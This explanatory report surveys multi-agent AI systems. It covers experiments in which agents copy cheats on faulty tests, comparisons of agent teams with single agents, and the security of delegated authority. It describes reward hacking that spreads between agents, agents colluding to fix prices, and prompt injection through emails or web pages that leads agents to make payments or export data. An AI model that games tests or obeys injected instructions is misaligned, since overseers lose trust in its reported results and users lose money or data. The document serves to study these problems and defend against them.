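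On the other problem, cheating didn't spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The network result therefore depends on a single programming problem and doesn't show that 44% is typical. Cheating reached more agents when links were random (34%) than when neighbours were mostly linked to one another (26%), but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

Some agents may also have cheated because they learned from their teammates' failures that honest work wouldn't pass. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

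### From experiments to working systems

Vaid's experiments show what can cause agents to cheat, because they compare groups that differ in one respect. They don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Every problem had a test that correct code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most working systems have some bad tests, but they rarely have one for every task. The sample is also narrower than the total of 20,111 agents suggests, since about 80% were GPT-5.6 Luna and the total counts an agent again in each round.

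Vaid cites a less controlled case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents did research as a group. Some agents reported a cheat to the others but had no way to stop it from spreading. This makes it less likely that copying happens only because records were planted, although one case can't show how often it happens either.

Anthropic's experiments have a similar limit. Most of the groups were copies of one model, and the agents worked for hours without a person watching. Those conditions would be closer to a company that leaves hundreds of similar agents running overnight with access to the same code. If a company checked on its agents every few minutes, it might end a conflict before it became serious.

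The experiments show that developers who test each agent only on its own can badly underestimate the risk of using it in a team. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone and in nearly all cases after seeing one accepted cheat.

### Remedies

Vaid tested several ways to reduce cheating. The table shows the share of agents that cheated without and with each remedy. The rates without a remedy differ because the remedies were tested in separate experiments.

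| Remedy | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest agent's warning in the team chat | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings in the team chat | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in a network of 256 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 12% |
| An honest agent's note in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
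| A note admitting that the test was faulty | GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| A statement that the record was for information only | GPT-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

Warnings in the chat worked best, but the first three results come from records that didn't label the cheat as accepted. When the cheat was labeled as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. An honest agent therefore has to warn the others before the system approves the cheat, and it has to do so in the chat, because a note beside its own code hardly helped.

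An AI reviewer was better at spotting cheating than at stopping it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected.

Cheating carried over to new work less often when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and went straight on to a new problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. New agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. A system that gives each subtask to a new subagent may therefore limit the spread of cheating, provided the subagent can't read the old record.

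For the overloaded job queue, Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules. Whether that works would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. More communication doesn't always help, since the agents that built the same few projects could already talk to one another, and the sellers used their private channel to fix prices.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A cheat written for one visible test would usually fail these hidden tests, and so wouldn't get the label that makes copying most likely. The experiments didn't test this recommendation, or whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop agents from copying them.

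## Does free choice beat a single agent or a fixed workflow?

This question contains two comparisons: a team of agents against a single agent, and an order that a model chooses against one that people wrote. These are separate because a team can work in a fixed sequence, such as planner, executor, then critic, and a single agent in a loop decides its own next step. Most experiments compare teams with single agents, so they answer only part of the question.

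### Equal budgets

Suppose one agent uses 10,000 tokens per problem and solves 60% of them, while a team of five uses 50,000 and solves 70%. The ten-point gain could come from dividing the work or from the extra 40,000 tokens. To find out, a researcher would have to give the single agent 50,000 tokens too, either for one long attempt or for five shorter ones followed by a vote. If it then solves 70%, dividing the work added nothing. Part of the Conductor's lead over its best worker disappeared in this way when that worker was allowed to write more.

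Tools and scoring have to match as well. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tests several team designs and a single agent with the same tools, scoring rules and token count, so a team can't win just by having a better search engine.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that required linking several facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning, before its final answer. The single agent spent the whole budget on one attempt, while each team split it among its members. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks for the single agent and three of the teams.

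| Thinking budget | One agent | Workers in sequence | Workers in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |

A hundred tokens is too few for any design to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent performed best or was statistically tied with the best. Its lead at 500 tokens is small, so the results are better evidence that most of these teams failed to improve performance than that they made it worse.

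Gemini 2.5 Pro was an apparent exception, scoring 60% alone and 66% in a debate on one benchmark with a budget of 500 tokens. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting didn't reliably control its reasoning. Teams, which make several calls, got more visible reasoning out of the same nominal budget.

### What a handoff can lose

Tran and Kiela explain their results with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C and pass on. Then:

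information about Y in M ≤ information about Y in C

A perfect reader would do at least as well with the original as with a summary, because every clue in the summary comes from the original and some may have been left out.

Real models, though, tend to overlook details in long texts, so a short, accurate summary can be more useful than the full record. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent must work with a long or cluttered context.

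Information lost in handoffs between agents can add up quickly. If a task needs five handoffs and each independently keeps the necessary information 95% of the time, all five succeed in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵), even if every agent does its own part perfectly. With ten handoffs, the figure is 60%. A check that repairs half of the losses would raise the success rate to 97.5% for each handoff and 88% for all five.

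Information can also be lost in handoffs through an orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which one subagent finds a flaw in the login system that affects another subagent's analysis of the program's structure. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, important details are often lost.

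### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison, with 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same prompts and tools. The designs were:

- one agent working alone
- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them
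- an orchestrator with workers
- peers who debate until they agree
- a hybrid, in which workers report to an orchestrator but can also talk to one another.

The table shows average success rates for three of the designs.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
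| Software problems | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | – |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In financial analysis, one worker could read the news about a merger while another read the company's filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and did none of them in enough depth.

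Crafting doesn't divide like that. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. Independent agents scored 17.0% here, even worse than the other teams.

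Averaged over all the team designs and benchmarks, using a team reduced performance by a relative 0.3%, which is practically nothing. Individual results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, so the choice of design matters a great deal for particular tasks. Always using an orchestrator would average 44.0% across the six rows, compared with 45.5% for one agent. Picking the best design in each row would average 51.3%, though about four fifths of that gain comes from financial analysis. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model that picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark.

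Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but in their model the link between a high single-agent score and smaller gains from extra agents was only a tendency once they accounted for having just six benchmarks. The table also shows exceptions on both sides of the 45% threshold. Peers improved on a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, while an orchestrator did worse than a single agent that completed only 34.4% of the command-line tasks.

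The same study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused during a run. The task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but a single agent had about three times as many successes per token as an orchestrated team with a similar overall success rate, so the teams must have used more tokens by that measure. Extra computation could explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, and it makes their losses in Minecraft look worse.

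Coordination also grows faster than the team. The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results is:

turns = 2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, although ten agents is more than they tested. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, then rose as coordination began to dominate. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall.

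### Careful models and hasty ones

The strongest models in that study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,514 questions about data spread over files, databases, documents and the web. Each model worked both alone and as a team, in which a planner divided the question among specialists and a verifier accepted their results or sent them back.

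| Type of model | Models | Change in accuracy with a team | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tools. Skipping tools was harder in a team, because the specialists had to return evidence that the planner requested. Extra computation doesn't explain most of the team's improvement. When Sourati and colleagues forced a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the team, it closed at most 37% of the gap with the team. The single agent typically ran one action and then repeated the answer it had already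 given.

This is the best evidence here that a team can add something a bigger budget can't. But changing the model would have helped more. GPT-5.5 averaged about 21% alone, and the team raised that by 35 points to about 56%. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 70% alone on the same benchmarks.

For the careful models, the team was worse and more expensive. For example, Astra had to find out whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Alone, it found the right answer in four calls. In the team, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as evidence about fraud, and after 41 calls the team reported that it couldn't determine the answer. More often the verifier was too lenient, approving 87% of the careful models' wrong answers.

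### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups:

| Source of the failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and system design | 44% | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
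| Poor coordination between agents | 32% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Checking the result | 24% | A checker approves a wrong answer |

Repeating steps was the most common failure, at about 16% of the total. Another 12% or so came from agents that didn't recognise when the task was over. Orchestrators get less training for that decision than for any other.

The systems ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current teams. The counts also show how teams fail, but not that a single agent would have succeeded. Single agents repeat themselves too. In Sourati and colleagues' tests of single agents, the models that gave up early repeated an identical action in more than a quarter of their runs. Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by redesigning some of the systems, so at least some of the problem came from poor design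 rather than from using several agents.

### Free order against fixed order

Few studies compare a free orchestrator directly with a fixed sequence. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) does so on visual puzzles. In its fixed pipeline, some agents explore the puzzle and others then define a solution. In the free version, an orchestrator can start new agents as it goes. With the same number of solution-writing agents, the orchestrator scored 5 to 10 points higher. At the same cost, its accuracy was comparable or better once the pipeline had stopped improving. The researchers chose the settings for this comparison on the same 400 puzzles used for the test, which may have inflated the results.

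In the AGENTORCH tests, deciding step by step also worked better than following plans that language models had written in advance. A workflow that a person has written and debugged would avoid most of the errors in those plans, so the tests don't show that free choice beats a good human-written workflow.

A fixed workflow doesn't need several agents either. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) took workflows designed for teams of agents and had one model play every role in a single conversation. When all the agents in the team used the same model, the single agent matched the team or slightly outperformed it, at a much lower cost. Much of the saving came from reusing calculations for text the model had already read, which separate agents would have to process again.

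An orchestrator's freedom to change course can also hurt its performance. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) compared an orchestrator with a single agent on 423 problems that involved proving programs correct. The orchestrator did well when a problem needed a different kind of proof, because it could start a new subagent to try one. When a problem needed long work on one approach, each decision the orchestrator made could interrupt that work. The two performed about equally up to a limit of 20 on the study's scale of effort, but with GPT-5.4 the single agent was ahead at 50.

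### Anthropic's experience

In June 2025 Anthropic described the system behind Claude's research feature, in which an orchestrator sends subagents to look into different parts of a question at the same time. In Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone.

Anthropic reported that single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on the BrowseComp research test. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's account as an argument that much of teams' advantage comes from extra computation.

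Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* later reported that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks or models behind that range. It recommends teams when irrelevant material is filling up an agent's context, when parts of a task can run in parallel, or when specialists would choose tools better or focus better. To keep its context clear, a customer service agent could have a subagent read 2,000 tokens of order history and return the 50 to 100 that matter.

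Anthropic also advises dividing work among agents by the information each task requires. An agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too, since it already knows how the feature should behave. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens coordinating than doing the work.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) goes further and advises companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent that loads tools and instructions, called skills, only when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, this design often did better than a team of agents or a single enormous prompt, and often cost less and ran faster. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that in one customer's measurements, the single agent was roughly twice as fast as the customer's multi-agent system.

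The evidence behind this advice is hard to judge. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and it set out to describe deployments that had benefited from the change, so companies where the change failed would be missing. Many of the teams also had an obviously flawed design in which each department had built its own subagent, so the system copied the organisation chart. But Anthropic charges developers by the token, so it has little commercial reason to recommend a design that uses fewer tokens.

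Much of what Anthropic advises companies to remove is structure that people imposed, such as fixed chains of reasoning steps and classifiers that sort requests into categories. Removing it gives the remaining agent more say over what happens next, so the advice is not an argument against free choice.

Graham Neubig of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had made a similar case in his 2024 article *Don't Sleep on Single-Agent Systems*. He argued that one strong model with general tools and suitable instructions can often do the work of several specialized agents.

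Teams are most useful when a job is too big for one context or when time matters more than money. Moonshot's swarm, for example, saved a lot of time on a task that required collecting many facts. But Anthropic warns that teams often take longer overall because they do much more computing, so a team probably saves time only when most of its work can run at once. A separate checking agent can also help, since it can test a program without knowing how another agent wrote it. It needs precise instructions, because checkers tend to run one or two tests and declare success.

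### When a fivefold cost is worth paying

Suppose a single agent costs $1 per task and a team costs $5. As with a router's choice between a cheap model and a strong one, the team is worth the extra $4 if:

(team's success rate − single agent's success rate) × value of a success > $4

If a success is worth $20, the team has to succeed 20 percentage points more often to justify its extra cost. If a success is worth $100, four points are enough. If it is worth less than $4, no improvement would justify the team.

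The same calculation works for Sourati and colleagues' results. For the models that answered without looking, a team pays for itself when a right answer is worth more than about 13 times the cost of a single agent's attempt. For the models that gave up early, the threshold is about 72 times that cost. For the careful models, a team loses money no matter how much a right answer is worth, because it costs more and is right less often.

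A team also has to beat the other ways of spending $5. If a program can check the answer reliably, a single agent could keep trying until it succeeds. An agent that solves 30% of tasks would solve 83% within five tries, at an average cost of about $2.80, if the tries were independent. In practice an agent often fails the same way each time, and then a different model or a fresh approach helps more than another try.

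### Which design suits which task

A fixed workflow suits a task whose steps are known and rarely change, such as matching each invoice to an order and sending any mismatch to an accountant. It is cheap to run and easy to test, but there is little evidence that it is more accurate than a capable agent. The main reasons to choose it are therefore cost, predictability and rules that require a certain order.

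One agent with tools is the best starting point for most other work, especially when each step depends on the last. In debugging, for example, the agent doesn't know what to check next until it sees the result of the previous test. The case for a single agent gets stronger as models improve at managing long contexts and finding their own tools.

A free orchestrator is most likely to be worth using when the task splits into large, fairly independent parts that nobody can list beforehand, and when a better answer is very valuable. Investigating a company before buying it would be one example, since a lawsuit found in one search may lead to three more searches. The orchestrator should also be able to work alone, without starting any workers. Kim and colleagues' teams didn't have that option in Minecraft, where working alone would have doubled the orchestrated team's success rate.

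## Who keeps authority when an agent delegates?

An agent that delegates a task involving money or private files must also give its helper some of its permission to spend the money or read the files. If the agent chose the helper itself, the person who gave that permission may not know which agent is now using it.

### A booking with three links

Suppose a traveller asks her assistant, an AI agent, to book a trip to Lisbon for at most $1,500, with a hotel room she can cancel. The assistant buys the flight and hires another company's agent to book the room. The hotel agent calls a payment tool, which charges her card. Without special safeguards, the request could change along the way like this:

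| | Traveller to assistant | Assistant to hotel agent | Hotel agent to payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Spend up to $1,500 and read her calendar | The same access, copied | Any charge that this access allows |
| Instructions | Flight and hotel on these dates, and she must be able to cancel the room | Three nights near the venue | An amount and a payee |
| Record | Her request | A message between two companies' agents | A charge in her name |
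| Responsibility | Her contract with the assistant's provider | Whatever the two companies agreed, if anything | The payment service's terms |

Permission stays broad because the easiest way to share access is to copy it. Many services give programs a bearer token, a digital pass that works for whoever holds it. An assistant that passes on its token lets the hotel agent do everything the assistant can do. Putting the card number in the prompt and asking the agent to stay within the budget is no better, because the limit then depends on the model obeying it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving the card with particular booking services, where ordinary software can enforce a spending limit.

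Meanwhile, the instructions get shorter as agents pass them on. In the example, the assistant leaves out the condition about cancelling when it writes to the hotel agent. The hotel agent has no reason to ask about it, since a non-refundable room fits everything it was told. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows a term from research on organisations, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a subordinate follows without thinking. It argues that small misunderstandings can spread quickly down a long chain because current models comply with almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule.

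Logs can also mislead about who acted. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token to export a customer list at 2 a.m. because of instructions on a web page. The logs show only the employee's name. OAuth token exchange, a technical standard published in 2020, allows one token to identify both the person who delegated and the agent that acted. Darinor, a company blog, claims most agent systems don't use it.

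If the traveller later cancels and loses $600 on the room, each step will look correct on its own. The payment was valid, the hotel agent followed its instructions and the assistant kept to the budget.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has authority for one purpose and is misled into using it for another. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988, using an example that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler had permission to write statistics in a protected folder, which also held a billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the place to save some output. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the compiler overwrote it.

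*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions: the user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. This definition seems slightly too broad, because a program for changing passwords also meets all four conditions when it edits a protected file that users can't edit themselves. The program's owner wants it to do that, but nobody wanted the compiler to overwrite the bills.

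*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces the same problem through a chain of agents. A user lets an orchestrator read an inbox to summarise the invoices. One email contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user only allowed reading. The finance subagent can make payments, so the payment tool receives a valid credential and sends the money. The tool can check who is calling it, but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

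Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's user had to name the billing file openly in a command, but an attacker can hide a request to an agent in a document or a tool's reply. A language model may also ignore the hidden text in one run and follow it in the next, so a test can easily miss the problem.

The misleading request can also come from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks a second agent that has it to act on its behalf. Language models are especially likely to comply, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever writes the prompt. For example, a hotel agent that can't read the traveller's calendar could ask her assistant what is in it.

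### Passing on narrower permissions

The usual remedy is for each agent to pass on only the permissions that the subtask needs, which security researchers call attenuation. The rule is:

permissions passed on ⊆ permissions held

The symbol means that everything on the left is also on the right, so an agent can pass on only permissions it already has. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this rule to every link in a chain. The principal (here the traveller) keeps the authority, and each agent receives only a limited power to act.

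The assistant could let the hotel agent spend up to $600 on one room for the right dates, with the permission expiring that evening and no access to the calendar. Once the hotel agent has found a room, it could narrow the permission again, to a single payment of $540 to a named hotel.

Software can enforce limits on delegated authority with a chain of signatures. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the new permission. When an agent tries to use a permission, a program follows the signatures back from that agent to the original grant. At every link, it checks that the signature is genuine, the permission is no wider than the one above it, and nobody has cancelled it. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid.

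In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) used a simulation to measure how much damage narrowing a subagent's permissions can prevent. The simulated system had 8,100 possible actions, and in 2,000 cases an attacker controlled a subagent. With a copied bearer token, the subagent could take all 8,100 actions. With narrowed permissions, it could take only the actions its subtask required, an average of 1.5. The size of the drop mostly reflects how the researchers set up the simulation. The more useful finding is that with narrowed permissions, the number of actions open to the subagent no longer grows with the system.

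Their program also resisted 11 planned attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked only if the thief could also pose as the agent it belonged to. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, so a test by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

Common software for building agents doesn't narrow permissions by default when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, although none is presented as a security system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter because it ties each token to one server, but it doesn't require permissions to narrow with delegation either.

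Narrow permissions only block actions that fall outside them. If the hotel agent has a $600 limit, hidden text on a web page could still cause it to book a terrible room for $590. *DelegateGuard* (2026) addresses part of this problem by tying a permission to a purpose and labelling the places where data may go. But if a permission is too narrow, the job fails. The same agent can't book a $610 room, even if it is the only one left. An orchestrator that chooses its helpers freely therefore also has to predict which permissions each will need.

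### Intelligent AI Delegation

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a task. Roughly, authority is the permission to act, responsibility is the duty to do the job, and accountability is the obligation to answer for the result. Their framework sets several requirements for this transfer.

An agent should delegate only work that someone can check, splitting any subtask it can't check until it can check each part. For example, it can check whether a room is under $600 and the guest can cancel it, but not whether a hotel is "pleasant". Splitting "pleasant" into location, noise and cleanliness helps, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters. Tomašev and colleagues propose that helpers put down a deposit, which they can lose if there is a dispute and a panel of human experts or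 AI agents rules against them.

Permissions should narrow each time an agent delegates, and agents should need permission to grant permissions. If the hotel agent is competent to book a room but a poor judge of other agents, the assistant could stop it from hiring any or require an outside check first. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should cancel its permissions and those of every agent below it.

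Each agent should be accountable to the one that delegated to it. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, B must check C's work and sign a statement that it has done so. A checks B's own work and the signed statement. B can't excuse a failure by blaming C, though it can seek compensation from C. This saves A from inspecting every agent in a long chain, but a signature only proves that B vouched for the work. Verifiers can be too lenient, as they were in the tests by Sourati and colleagues, and agents further up the chain would then accept their mistakes.

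Long chains should also have what Tomašev and colleagues call liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Before hiring the hotel agent, the traveller's assistant would have to either promise to cover her losses from that agent's mistakes or ask whether she wants to go ahead. Since software has no money of its own, the promise would be worth something only if a company or an insurer backed it.

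Nobody has yet tested this framework as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues compared it with existing protocols and found large gaps. In the A2A protocol, for instance, a client accepts a task marked as completed without further verification. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a person sign a mandate that caps what an agent can spend, but it doesn't check the quality of the work, hold payment until the work passes a check, or provide a way to recover the money.

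They also worry that strong checks will be expensive, so people with less money will have to rely on unchecked agents. They propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone but don't estimate its cost.

### Signed proof of who authorised what

The framework by South and colleagues is narrower and closer to existing technology. It is designed to let a booking service confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent and check which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do.

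It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of the user's identity. The traveller's booking would work like this:

1. She logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token confirming who she is.
2. She registers her assistant with the provider. The assistant gets its own token, which can describe its abilities and limitations.
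3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and contains the limits on the task and an expiry date.
4. The assistant shows the tokens to the booking service, which checks them before selling anything.

The limits need to be precise enough for software to enforce. South and colleagues suggest that the traveller write them in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and then approve the rules. They advise against relying on the original wording alone, because models can interpret phrases such as "sensitive data" in different ways. They also recommend focusing on what an agent can access, since files and accounts are easier to list than every action it might take.

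When one agent delegates to another, the second agent sends back its own formal version of the limits. The person or the first agent approves this version and keeps a copy. In the Lisbon example, the hotel agent might reply that it will book one room for under $600. The missing cancellation condition would be visible before anyone paid, although someone would still have to notice it.

South and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The traveller might have to log in separately for every service, and the identity provider could see which services her agent uses. The language model could mistranslate her wishes without her noticing. Some limits work only if the other company enforces them. Even a perfect token proves only what she authorised, not that the agent chose well within those limits.

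OAuth is widely used, but there is still no accepted standard for signed delegation between agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts. One of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include employees of Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Another IETF draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (July 2026), combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation over several links. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that an IETF group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it.

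The US government is at a similar stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency asked in a paper how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do (NIST, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as collecting comments.

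Payment companies have published standards of their own. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that lets merchants confirm an agent's identity, and AP2. AP2 ties each signed mandate to the contents of the transaction, so an agent can't use a mandate for a hotel room to buy something else.

### Identifiers for agents

Signed delegation works only if each agent has an identity to put in the token. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A model's name isn't enough, because thousands of copies of the same model can be working for different people.

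*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as every Boeing 747 has its own registration. After an accident, investigators can use the registration to find out about that plane and others of the same type. An agent's identifier could similarly help investigators find and stop the instance that caused harm. The paper describes identifiers as most justified where agents make financial transactions or contact people.

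Subagents make authority harder to trace, because an orchestrator may start hundreds of them and end them minutes later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents can currently create other agents without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes giving each short-lived subagent a cryptographic key that serves as its identity, so nobody has to look it up in a directory. Long-lived agents would have an identity tied to their operator's website.

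Identifiers can also cause problems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal them or use them to target particular agents and their users. A website that also deals with people and ordinary software may struggle to demand an identifier from every agent. Agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026) also asks, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, what identifying agents would mean for the people they represent. A single permanent identifier could let shops connect all of a traveller's bookings.

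### Limits on the agent's choice

People can also restrict which agents an orchestrator can choose, how much those agents can spend and how long the chain of delegation can get. Each of these limits has gaps that the others can partly cover.

Customers can exclude agents from the pool used by Sakana AI's Fugu, but Sakana AI plans to expand the pool, and an exclusion list doesn't automatically cover later additions. A company that must know where its data goes would be safer with a list of approved agents. It also needs to control which agents those can delegate to. *AGENTCAP* does this with rules that specify which types of agent may delegate to which others.

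Narrowing permissions doesn't by itself cap total spending. Suppose the hotel agent has a $600 limit and gives two helpers a $600 limit each. Neither helper's limit exceeds the hotel agent's, but together they could spend $1,200. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that Prakash's protocol has this gap, because it checks each token's limit and leaves the total to other software. A running balance that assigns each dollar to only one agent at a time would close the gap. This is fairly easy when one program runs all the agents, as in Anthropic's development kit, but harder when the agents belong to different companies.

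A depth limit sets how many times in a row agents can pass work on, but it doesn't limit how many agents take part. If every agent starts five helpers, a depth limit of three still allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 helpers. Keeping that number small requires a separate cap on the total.

**Time and conditions.** *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its permission expires. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds permissions that apply, for example, only in one region or only after several people approve them. People must also be able to cancel a permission early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that subagents can keep running after their supervisor stops, and that checking permissions only at the start of a long task won't catch a later cancellation. If the traveller cancels her trip, the hotel agent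 has to stop too.

**Human approval.** Asking a person to approve costly or irreversible steps can catch mistakes that the other limits allow. If the traveller sees "$540, non-refundable" before paying, she can reject the room. But Tomašev et al. and South et al. both warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. If each of those 155 agents sent her one request, reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take about 52 minutes. Systems should therefore save these requests for important or uncertain steps, though neither proposal establishes how many a person can review carefully.

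**Logs.** A useful log records every delegation as well as every payment. In Prakash's protocol, each delegation adds a signed entry that names both agents, narrows the permission and gives the purpose. The agent that finishes the work can add an optional final entry with the cost and whether anyone checked the result. Zhang has published a format for recording when an orchestrator starts, instructs and stops other agents, along with a program that checks whether a log follows it. Such a log could show that the assistant left out the condition about cancelling, but not necessarily why.

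### What the safeguards cost

The technical checks take very little computer time:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| One permission check by Dantuluri and Sundi's program | 0.0026 milliseconds |
| Time added to a tool call by Prakash's protocol | 0.22 milliseconds |
| Time added to a run with several agents by the same protocol | 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total |
| Data added to the token at each delegation | 340 to 380 bytes |

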